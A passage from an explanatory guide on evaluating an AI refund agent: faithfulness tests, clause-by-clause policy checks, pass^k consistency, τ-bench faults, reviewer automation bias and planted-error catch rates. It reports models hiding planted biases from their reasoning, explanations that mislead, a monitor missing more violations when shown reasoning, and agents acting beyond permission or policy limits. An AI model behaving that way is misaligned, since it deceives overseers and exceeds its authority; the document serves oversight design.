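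Effects this small can't be detected in a single case, so the researchers counted changes in both directions. The retailer can do the same by giving the agent 200 requests twice, once worded politely and once angrily. Suppose the agent pays 14 of them only when the message is polite and four only when it is angry. If tone made no difference, the 18 changes should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 14 to four would occur about 3% of the time, while a split of ten to eight could easily happen by chance.

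If the retailer tests many factors, it should divide the permitted error rate among them, as Arcuschin and colleagues did and as it would for repeated checks during the trial. With ten factors and a total error rate of 5%, it would test each factor at 0.5%, so it would need more requests before it could conclude that the tone had an effect.

The researchers also checked their method by secretly instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain features and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method caught 34 of the 40 planted biases. It can find only factors that a person or a model has proposed for testing. An edit can also change more than it should. For example, a reviewer who makes an angry message polite could easily delete a useful detail about the damage. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this sort of reason.

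### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

A false explanation would matter less if reviewers could tell it was false. In a controlled experiment with 308 participants, Kim and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's judgement. Each participant answered difficult yes-or-no questions with advice from a fictional AI model. The researchers varied whether the advice was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

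| What participants saw | Agreed with correct advice | Agreed with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice. Sources alone led them to accept more correct advice and less wrong advice, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Agreement with wrong advice was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study.

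*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern from another experiment. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without).

Explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right. The group that saw explanations also recovered from wrong advice more often, though still less than half the time.

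A likely reason for the difference is that LSAT questions contain the information needed to judge an argument, whereas Kim and colleagues asked about obscure facts. Their results support this. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave participants something to check. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with wrong advice 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not.

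A reviewer at the refunds desk can check the agent's explanation more easily if it names a record. The reviewer can quickly verify "Delivered on 3 March, requested on 17 April", but "the customer's account seems inconsistent" gives them nothing to look up. If each case involves five claims and each claim takes two minutes to check, checking every claim behind the agent's 116 refusals would take about 19 hours. Checking only the deciding fact in each case would take about four hours. This shortcut relies on the agent naming the right fact, which the changed-fact test can check.

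Explanations also contain some real information about how a model will behave. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked other models to predict what each of 18 models would decide when a case changed slightly. The predictors tried with and without the model's explanation of its original decision. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

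gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had made the same decision, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

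However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The retailer could run a similar test by asking reviewers to predict the agent's decision on a changed request. If the explanations don't improve their predictions, reviewers shouldn't rely on them to save time.

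Explanations can mislead automated reviewers too. Exame describes a simulated security test in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The number of cases and the reason it missed more are unknown, and in the tests for Astra's system card, access to the reasoning generally helped. A retailer that uses a model to check its agent should therefore measure how many errors the checker catches with and without the explanation.

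### What an explanation must contain

The retailer can require the agent to write four short entries instead of a persuasive paragraph: the deciding facts, the rule it applied, the alternatives it rejected and what would change its answer. For a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes, the entries might look like this.

| Entry | What the agent writes | How the reviewer checks it |
|---|---|---|
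| Deciding facts | Delivered 3 March, requested 17 April: 45 days | Open the delivery record and the message |
| Rule applied | Requests must arrive within 30 days of delivery | Read the saved version of the policy |
| Alternatives rejected | Pay: no exception applies. Refer: the order and courier systems show the same delivery date | Look for an exception or a conflicting record |
| What would change the answer | Delivery on or after 18 March | Change the date and run the agent again |

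The alternatives matter because an agent can cite a true fact and a real rule for a refusal and still overlook an exception. They also show whether the agent considered referring the case.

The last entry is the easiest to test and the one the agent is most likely to get wrong. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven models to change the facts of a case so that their own prediction would change. When the models could change the facts freely, they nearly always succeeded, but often with changes too extreme to be useful. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave it the maximum size and number of rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the success rate on the income task fell from about 97% to 36%, and the models usually changed too little to alter their predictions.

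An agent should find it easier to state a written limit, such as 30 days, than the point at which it would predict a higher income, but the reviewer still has to test a sample of these entries. If the agent says it would approve payment with a delivery date of 18 March, but repeatedly refuses the request when it is run with that date, the reviewer records the original decision as correct and the explanation as false. The retailer should not let reviewers use the shortcut for that class of case until engineers have found the cause and a new sample has passed.

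## Checking recommendations against policy

A recommendation can be accurate, well supported and honestly explained and still break the organisation's rules. The invented retailer's agent did this when it agreed to send a refund to a different card. A reviewer who asks only whether a recommendation "follows the refund policy" tends to approve anything that looks reasonable. The reviewer can spot breaches more easily by checking the recommendation against each clause of the policy in turn.

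### Turning a policy into checks

The retailer first splits its refund policy into, say, five clauses, each with one main requirement. It marks each clause as either a fixed rule, which any two careful readers would apply the same way, or a matter of judgement. It also notes what the clause doesn't cover and who may grant exceptions.

| Clause | Requirement | Kind | Silent on | Who may grant an exception |
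|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time limit | Refuse requests made more than 30 days after delivery | Fixed rule | Parcels that never arrived | A manager |
| 2. Proof | The customer gives reasonable proof of the problem | Judgement | Faults that a photograph can't show | Senior staff |
| 3. Value limit | The agent may pay up to $200, and a manager decides larger refunds | Fixed rule | Two refunds on one order | Nobody |
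| 4. Repeat claims | Staff decide any claim from a customer who has had three refunds in 12 months | Fixed rule | Whether partial refunds count | A manager |
| 5. Exceptions | Senior staff may waive clause 2, and managers clauses 1 and 4, if they record a good reason | Judgement | What counts as a good reason | Nobody |

The reviewer gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the recommendation complies with each fixed rule. Where the policy calls for judgement, the reviewer asks whether an experienced employee could reasonably have reached the same view.

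The "silent on" column takes the most work. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, suggests checking every clause before looking at any agent's work, by asking whether it covers the situation, whether it settles borderline cases, whether it combines clearly with the other clauses, and whether it relies on an unstated assumption. The retailer's time limit assumes that there was a delivery. The value limit doesn't combine clearly with the other clauses. If an order contained two lamps at $130 each and both arrived broken, the agent could pay two refunds that are each within the limit but total $260.

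Cao used these questions to check the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and found 15 gaps in the airline's policy and two in the shop's. For example, the airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets but lets any passenger upgrade. The policy doesn't settle whether a passenger with one of these tickets may upgrade and then change the flight.

The shop's two gaps did no harm because its software rejected further changes once an agent had modified an order. The airline's software checked much less. Like the shop, the retailer can program its refund tool to reject any request that would take the total refunded on an order above $200. During the trial, the tool should also log rejected requests, because an agent that keeps trying to exceed the limit may ignore rules that no software enforces.

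Policies also govern the steps that lead to a decision. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuard* that an agent may have to read a record or get the customer's explicit consent before it acts, and that checking only the final request would not reveal a skipped step.

### A sensible refund that breaks the value limit

Suppose a customer writes six days after delivery that her $260 coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank. Her photograph shows the crack, and she has never made a claim before. The agent recommends paying her $260.

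| Clause | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time limit | Followed | Six days after delivery |
| 2. Proof | Followed | The photograph shows the damage |
| 3. Value limit | Broken | $260 is above $200, so the agent should have referred the case |
| 4. Repeat claims | Followed | No earlier refunds |
| 5. Exceptions | Not relevant | Nobody may waive clause 3 |

A manager looks at the file and says she would have paid too. The recommendation is still a policy failure, because clause 3 gives that decision to her and the agent made it instead. The agent could not know that she would agree, since she might have known about a recall of that machine or a run of fraudulent claims with similar photographs.

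The $200 limit caps the loss from a mistake only if it also applies to convincing claims, since a competent fraudster's claim will be convincing too. If reviewers excused every breach that turned out well, luck would partly decide which breaches counted. A manager who thinks the limit is too low can propose a higher one for all cases.

In the sample of 600 requests, the agent recommended paying four that it should have referred. The coffee machine request is one of them, so it counts as a serious error. The reviewer adds the note "money owed, value limit broken" so that readers can distinguish it from a payment to a fraudster.

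### Deciding similar cases in the same way

An agent can follow the policy in one case and break it in an identical one. Even when a clause allows either answer, customers will object if the answer depends on luck. The retailer therefore tests consistency separately, first by running the same case several times. This takes little effort because the agent cannot act on its recommendations and a program can compare them.

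A useful measure is the share of cases that the agent gets right on all k runs, usually written pass^k. If an agent has a 90% chance of being right on each run and the runs are independent, its chance of being right eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

Runs are seldom independent in this way, because some cases are easy for the agent and others are beyond it. If pᵢ is the chance of a right answer on case i, and there are N cases, then

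pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N.

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of being right on every case, while another is always right on 90% of cases and always wrong on the rest. Both score 90% on a single run, but over eight runs the first is right every time on 43% of cases and the second on 90%. The second agent is also easier to manage, because the retailer can look for what the failed cases have in common and send similar cases to staff.

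Real agents fall between these extremes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on a Sonnet model that attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 19.3% of its runs. If each run had passed independently at that rate, the model would have passed all five on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 13.8%. Differences between tasks accounted for over three quarters of the variation in its scores. But of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 all five times, and a single run could not have shown which 12.

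*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three reasons an agent's runs may differ: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in how the agent plans its work. An agent may also reach the same answer through different actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this separately because it makes compliance with the rules harder to audit. If the refund agent pays the same claim in five runs but opens the delivery record in only three, the reviewer should record the difference.

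The next test uses near-identical cases. A reviewer might change a torn $140 coat to a torn $150 jacket, or reorder the customer's sentences, and the recommendation should stay the same. Claims on either side of a limit, such as $199 and $201 when the limit is $200, should get different recommendations.

The last test uses pairs of cases that differ only in a personal trait, such as a name that suggests the customer's sex or ethnic background. The retailer counts changed answers in both directions, as it did for polite and angry messages. Suppose it runs the same 400 requests under two names, and the agent recommends 13 refunds only under the first name and two only under the second. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If the retailer followed these recommendations, customers with the second name would get 11 fewer refunds per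 400 requests.

This method of counting is McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses to compare an agent's reliability in two settings. The test can't detect a rule that is harder on one group. If the retailer requires photographs, customers without a smartphone will fail clause 2 more often, even if the agent treats both members of every pair alike. To find such effects, the retailer has to compare refusal rates among its real customers.

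### How well agents follow written policies

The pass^k measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark launched in June 2024 by Sierra, which builds customer service agents. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), in each task of the successor, τ²-bench, the agent must either refuse a request or make the correct change. Scoring depends on the final state of the database and what the agent tells the customer.

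| Test and model | Right on one run | Right on all runs | If runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o (2024) | about 61% | about 25% (8 runs) | 2% |
| τ-Banking, GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 runs) | 0.4% |
| τ-Banking, GPT-5.5 (later in 2026) | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 runs) | 2% |

Agents have become much better at the older tasks. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on a single run in the airline, retail and telecom tests. A second agent that checks the first can make it more consistent. Kang and colleagues added a checker that reads the conversation and the policy and tells the agent how to correct its mistakes. The share of airline tasks that agents got right in all four runs rose by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

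τ-Banking is harder because the agent has to find the rules first. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, wrote 97 tasks for a fictional financial company whose policies and product details fill 698 documents. An average task requires information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the policies for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it.

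Even when the researchers gave the agents the right documents, the best agent succeeded on only 39.7% of tasks, so finding the documents was not the only difficulty. Scores have since risen. In independent tests on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7%.

Sierra also found that many models took the expected actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card. A reviewer at the refunds desk should therefore look for actions that neither the customer nor the policy called for, as well as missing ones.

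### Faults in the benchmarks

Some of these failures come from errors in the benchmark. The *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline test on Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard of AI agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Some answer keys contradict the policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. On the other 26 tasks, Princeton HAL reports that the leading agent scored 83.1% for accuracy and 0.77 for consistency, where 1 means that an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task. Another agent scored 0.69 for consistency but only 32.1% for accuracy, so it often repeated the same mistakes.

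*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a correct answer that τ²-bench marked as wrong. A customer cancelled two reservations and asked what her other flights would cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The answer key required $1,628, which included the flights she had just cancelled.

Other faults make agents look better than they are. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that some τ-bench tasks have an empty answer key, which may reward guessing. *Veritas* (2026) tested τ²-bench's scoring with deliberately wrong answers close to the right ones. The scoring accepted at least one of these on 33 tasks, and it caught only 53% of them on average. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, repairing invalid tasks substantially raised the scores of strong models, while correcting a scoring fault lowered some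 models' scores.

*τ²-Bench* (2025) reports that the benchmark's reviewers simulated each task and refined the instructions. But a reviewer who tests one task at a time can easily miss an ambiguity in the policy behind it. The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Cao found that agents usually read this as excluding customers who keep their booking, but sending them the certificate was correct according to the answer key. On the two affected tasks, three models succeeded in only one of 24 runs.

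Such gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5, the strongest of the three models, succeeded in 64.5% of its runs on the other tasks but only 32.1% on these seven. The other two models lost about five points each. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were just harder, the weaker models should have lost more. Seven tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the effect, but the models were also less consistent on them, with 1.62 times as much variance between runs. If the refund agent keeps changing its answer to the same request, the retailer should therefore check whether the clause is unclear before blaming the agent.

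### Conflicting clauses and changes during the trial

Two clear clauses can still conflict. Suppose a customer who has had three refunds this year makes another claim 45 days after delivery. Under clause 1 the agent should refuse it, but under clause 4 a member of staff should decide. The retailer has to state which clause takes priority. Until it does, reviewers should accept either answer.

A ruling on an ambiguous clause should become part of the policy. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* release corrected many of the older tasks after Amazon, Anthropic and others found faults. But according to Cao, the corrections for the seven ambiguous airline tasks changed the customers' instructions or the answer keys, not the policy. Two tasks that depend on the same question, whether a passenger may upgrade a ticket and then change the flight, now have opposite correct answers. A retailer that settles disputes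 one at a time without amending the clause will create the same kind of contradiction.

The retailer keeps its policy fixed during the trial if it can, but sometimes a change cannot wait. Suppose it cuts the time limit from 30 days to 14 on 1 June. It must also state whether the arrival date or the request date determines which limit applies, so that staff know how to treat a request made on 10 June about a parcel that arrived on 20 May. Reviewers judge each recommendation by the version of the policy that applied to the case, which is listed in the case record. In the first weeks after the change, some apparent errors will come from staff who still apply the old limit out of habit.

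Changing one clause can also alter decisions on cases that clause does not cover, because the model reads the whole policy at once. The retailer can find these effects by rerunning saved cases with the new text, but it still restarts the live count.

### The written rule or established practice

Staff often depart from a written rule for years without anyone changing it. Suppose the retailer's staff usually allow five extra days because some customers are away when their parcels arrive. Should the agent follow the written rule or the staff's usual practice?

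The case for the written rule is that someone with authority approved it, customers can read it, and reviewers can check it. A habit may have formed because refusing customers was awkward, and it may favour those who argue. Employees can ask a supervisor or draw on experience when a rule doesn't quite fit, but an agent usually can't.

The case for checking recommendations against practice is that companies wrote their policies for human employees and relied on them to make exceptions. Sierra's *hyper-τ-bench* reports that when the company builds agents for other businesses, it finds the requirements scattered across handbooks, support records, spreadsheets and what experienced staff know. An agent that applied only the handbook would introduce a stricter policy that nobody had chosen, and customers who had always received a few days' grace would lose it.

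The manager responsible for the refund policy should decide whether to allow the five extra days, not the agent, its reviewers or the engineer who writes its prompt. If she approves them, she should write them into clause 1. If she doesn't, staff have to stop allowing them too, or the answer will depend on who handles the request. The agent should refer such requests until she decides. If staff can't describe a habit clearly enough for a reviewer to check, they should keep handling the cases it covers.

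Her decision can change the agent's score. Suppose ten of the 600 requests arrived 31 to 35 days after delivery. The employees who set the reference decisions followed the usual practice and paid all ten. The agent recommended paying six and refusing four. The four refusals therefore count as errors, even though they follow clause 1.

If the manager upholds the 30-day limit, reviewers have to rescore all ten requests. The agent's four refusals become correct and its six payments become serious errors, so its matches fall from 564 to 562 and its serious errors rise from 10 to 16. Rescoring only the four disputed refusals would raise its matches to 568 and leave the six wrong payments counted as matches.

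### Recording a fault in the policy

Reviewers need a way to record such a case without blaming the agent or ignoring the problem. If the agent refused a request 33 days after delivery, the entries might look like this.

| Entry | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Policy version and clause | Version in force on the request date, clause 1 |
| Agent's reading | Refuse, because 33 days is over the limit |
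| Other defensible reading | Pay, because staff allow 35 days |
| Fault | Practice differs from the written rule |
| Separate error by the agent | None |
| Who decides | Manager responsible for refunds |
| Score until then | Reported separately |

The entry for a separate error matters because an unclear clause doesn't excuse unrelated mistakes. If the agent had also misread the delivery date, that would still count against it.

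Any bad result could be excused by calling the policy unclear, so Cao attributes a failure to the policy only if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or silent, and a competent person could have defended the same decision. The retailer can adapt these conditions for cases where practice differs from the text. It can also have someone who hasn't seen the agent's answer judge whether the clause is unclear. If no reading of the policy supports the reference decision, the reviewer should correct the reference decision instead.

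Until the manager decides, the retailer reports the ten late requests separately. On the other 590, the agent matched the reference decision 558 times (94.6%) and made the same ten serious errors.

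## Choosing reviewers and measuring what they miss

Reviewers at the invented retailer found ten serious errors in the agent's 600 recommendations. The agent may have made more, because a bad claim that fooled both the agent and the reviewers would count as a correct payment. The retailer can reduce such misses by choosing its reviewers carefully and controlling what they see before they decide. It can also plant errors to estimate how many real ones the reviewers miss.

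### Who should review

A reviewer needs to be able to decide the case without the agent. At the refunds desk, that means someone who already handles claims and knows which courier records to open. A person who couldn't decide the claim alone can only judge whether the agent's answer sounds reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do, and that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

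Reviewers need time and authority as well as skill. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on the safety of AI in health care, cites work arguing that a clinician's presence achieves little unless the clinician can judge the output and has room to think, authority to decide and a real chance to intervene. The retailer can meet these conditions by taking reviewers off the ordinary queue for part of the day and giving them their own logins to the order and courier systems. The project manager may ask the panel to reconsider a verdict but may not change it, and reviewers must be free to conclude that the agent has failed.

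Nobody who gains from the launch should review the cases or choose the reviewers. This rules out the agent's engineers, its supplier and any manager whose bonus depends on the project. Refund staff have interests too, since some may fear for their jobs and others may want to stop handling dull claims. The retailer can pair them with colleagues from its audit team and check whether the two groups judge the same cases differently.

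In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) tested Paige Prostate in three English hospitals. The program marks suspected cancer on images of prostate tissue. Its maker helped design the study and write the paper but had no part in analysing the data, which is a sensible division. However, the pathologists were a self-selected group with an interest in AI, which may have made them more favourable to it.

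The law gives little help in choosing reviewers. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the EU's AI Act mandates human oversight of high-risk AI systems and requires providers to enable awareness of people's tendency to rely too much on these systems. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* notes that legislation does not define the competencies overseers need. The same paper reports that warning people about AI errors makes them less likely to adopt the AI's bias, so a short briefing before the trial is an easy precaution.

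### How wrong advice affects professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer with less checking than it needs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. A refund reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a payment even though the file contains the customer's signature for the parcel. An error of omission would be failing to look for earlier refunds because the agent didn't mention any.

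*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, from fields including psychology and human factors engineering. Romeo and Conti treat automation bias as a critical challenge in health care, law and public administration, but the size of the effect varies widely between experiments.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

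In another randomised study, of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to *From model failure to system harm*. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from this effect.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that found much less harm. Pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell in 32 observations, and in 12 of these the pathologist had adopted the model's mistake. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the model was wrong.

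A hospital may care most about the 0.2%, because it wants to know whether pathologists do better overall with the model. The retailer is counting the agent's errors, so it needs to know what share of the wrong recommendations its reviewers miss. The experiments differ too much in their tasks and participants for the retailer to use a figure from any of them.

Showing evidence with an answer can make a mistake more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each for *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

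The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign persuasive sources at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder. Still, a refund reviewer could be misled in the same way by a genuine courier note that reports a lost parcel but belongs to another order.

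### Deciding the case before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer can decide the case before seeing the recommendation, or can judge the recommendation directly. The instructions for Paige Prostate, a program that looks for cancer in slide images, require the pathologist to decide first. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the FDA's 2021 decision summary, describes the steps. The pathologist examines the whole image and chooses "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer" (ask for more information) before activating the program. If the program finds the slide suspicious, it marks the single spot most likely to be cancer and, if the pathologist had not diagnosed cancer, prompts another look starting there. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

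In the study behind the FDA's decision, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, first alone and immediately afterwards with the program. They recognised 89.5% of the cancer slides alone and 96.8% with help, counting a deferral as recognition. They recorded their first answers, so the FDA could see what changed. On average, a pathologist working alone called 18 of the 171 cancer slides harmless. With the program's help, the pathologist changed about 13 of these, mostly to "defer", and wrongly cleared fewer than one that had been suspicious before. Some of this improvement may have come from looking twice, since every assisted reading was a second reading. The FDA notes that the study did not evaluate final diagnoses, which usually depend on several biopsies.

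Browning and colleagues used the same order with real patients. Pathologists locked their report, opened the program's output and then followed up certain disagreements with a further test or a colleague's opinion. They changed 21 of 386 diagnoses (5.4%), and five of the changes could have affected treatment. A retailer that records its reviewers' first decisions could count how often they changed them after seeing the agent's recommendation, and in which direction.

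Reviewers who decide before seeing the agent's answer can still rely on it. One pathologist in the study noticed a tiny suspicious area and considered a further test, but recorded it as benign because they expected the program to flag it, which it did. A refund reviewer might similarly skip the courier's record, expecting the agent to have read it. The retailer can discourage this by scoring reviewers only on the decision they make before seeing the agent's answer.

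People who judge answers directly tend to accept too many of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which surgeons rated AI answers about complex heart operations and could revise their ratings after seeing expert answers. They changed 7.57% of ratings from positive to negative and 2.59% from negative to positive.

How much the order matters is less clear when the AI is helping with the decision. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised trial to compare ways for clinicians to work with an AI system. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, although clinicians and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. That trial measured the quality of diagnoses. A retailer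 measuring the agent's errors has a further reason to prefer an independent first decision, because it can serve as a reference decision.

The disadvantage of deciding first is the time it takes. One of the three English hospitals stopped doing it after 11 cases because the detailed data entry and compulsory follow-up took too long. At the other two, the study's rules required follow-up in 142 of the 386 cases. When pathologists could see the program's output throughout, one hospital issued reports 30.1 hours sooner on average than it had without the program, but the other two showed no significant change. These figures don't compare deciding first with seeing the output throughout.

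Suppose a refund reviewer needs ten minutes to decide a case before seeing the agent's recommendation and two more to compare the decisions, but only four to judge the recommendation directly. For 600 cases, deciding first would take 120 hours and direct review would take 40. The extra eight minutes per case are worthwhile for high-value claims, new types of case and the random sample from which the retailer calculates its error rate. Direct review is reasonable where a reviewer can quickly verify the deciding fact, such as a delivery date. Before relying on it, the retailer can plant errors in the agent's recommendations, assign them at random to the two methods, and check whether direct review catches about as many.

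### What an approval rate shows

People who approve one request after another may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything.

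A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. If 97 of every 100 commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Users may reject plans more often than commands simply because they have preferences about how the agent should do the work. A perfect reviewer of the refund agent would approve 94% of its recommendations, since 564 of the 600 match the reference decision. Someone who approved all 600 without opening a file would have an approval rate only six points higher.

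Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence of fatigue. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the experiment compares different people at different stages and does not track individuals as they tired.

### Planting errors and correcting the count

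A planted error is a recommendation that the retailer knows is wrong and puts among the real ones. To make 50 of them, the retailer takes old claims that staff should have refused or referred, confirms the right answer from evidence that arrived later, and attaches a recommendation to pay. It removes the later evidence from the files and updates every date so that reviewers can't recognise the claims. It then sends them through the same review as the 600 real cases, spread over several weeks. Reviewers know that some errors are planted, but not which ones.

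Planting cases with known errors is safe during a validation stage, because no program carries out the payment if the reviewers miss the error. The retailer also excludes the planted cases from the agent's score.

Suppose the reviewers catch 35 of the 50, or 70%. If they catch real serious errors at the same rate, the ten they found are about 70% of the total:

estimated errors = errors found / catch rate = 10 / 0.70 ≈ 14.

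About four serious errors probably went unnoticed, so the agent's error rate is about 2.4% instead of the uncorrected 1.7%. At 400 requests a week, the retailer should expect nine or ten wrong payments instead of seven.

Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, so the ten errors found could imply a total of 12 to 18. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to about 13 to 16. Neither range accounts for chance in how many errors the agent made in these 600 cases.

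The calculation is only accurate if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the retailer plants obvious mistakes, the reviewers will catch most of them and the estimate will be too low. Suppose they catch 70% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones. If they found ten real errors, the actual total would be 20, but the retailer would estimate 14. Modeling planted errors on real ones helps, but the retailer can only copy mistakes that someone has noticed. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which may make reviewers more alert than usual.

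The calculation also assumes that reviewers don't mark correct recommendations as wrong. If three of the ten supposed errors were false alarms, the estimated total based on the seven real ones would be ten. The retailer should have the panel confirm every serious error before using the formula.

The retailer also needs more cases if reviewers miss some errors. The 299 clean cases are enough to show an error rate below 1% only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, an agent with a 1% error rate will appear to have a rate of 0.7%, so the retailer needs 427 clean cases. At a catch rate of 55%, it would need 544.

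The results can also show where reviewers need training. Suppose they caught 17 of 20 planted errors that broke a fixed rule, but only 18 of 30 that they had to open another record to find. Putting the courier's full history on their screen would help more than telling them to be more careful.

### Double review and signs of decline

Two employees decide each refund case, and the planted errors show how much the second one adds. Suppose the first caught 28 of the 50, the second caught 27, and both caught the same 20. If the panel settled their disagreements correctly, together they caught 28 + 27 − 20 = 35, seven more than the first caught alone.

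If their mistakes had been independent, they would have caught about 40 together. They caught fewer because some claims are hard for everybody, so a third employee would probably help less than you would expect from the individual catch rates. The retailer also can't skip planting errors and instead estimate the total from the number both employees caught. A common formula that assumes independent reviewers gives a total of 28 × 27 / 20, or about 38 errors, when there were 50.

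Double review is most useful for expensive or ambiguous claims. The two reviewers must work separately, because a colleague's verdict can influence them just as the agent's can. In the English hospitals, a pathologist giving a further opinion could see both the first pathologist's view and the program's output. Browning and colleagues chose this to match normal practice, but it makes agreement weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

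The retailer should set the daily workload by how well people review, not by how many cases it wants to finish. It can compare catch rates early and late in a shift and shorten the shift if they fall. Anthropic's figure of 50 requests is not a suitable limit here, because a command may take seconds to read and a refund claim takes minutes. Rotating reviewers between types of claim breaks up long runs of similar approvals, and changing the pairs keeps two colleagues from gradually adopting the same habits. Frequent rotation has a drawback, though, because a reviewer who is new to damage claims will be slower and may miss more.

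Shorter reviews and fewer comments can be early signs that reviewers are losing concentration, but they can also mean that reviewers have become faster or that the week's cases were easy. A falling catch rate on equally difficult planted errors is stronger evidence of decline, but it takes longer to detect. If the retailer plants ten errors a week and reviewers really catch 70%, they will catch five or fewer in about 15% of weeks. A manager should therefore look at several weeks together before concluding that reviewers are getting worse. If they are, the retailer should have fresh reviewers repeat a sample of recent cases, since the agent may seem to have improved only because the original reviewers missed more of its errors.

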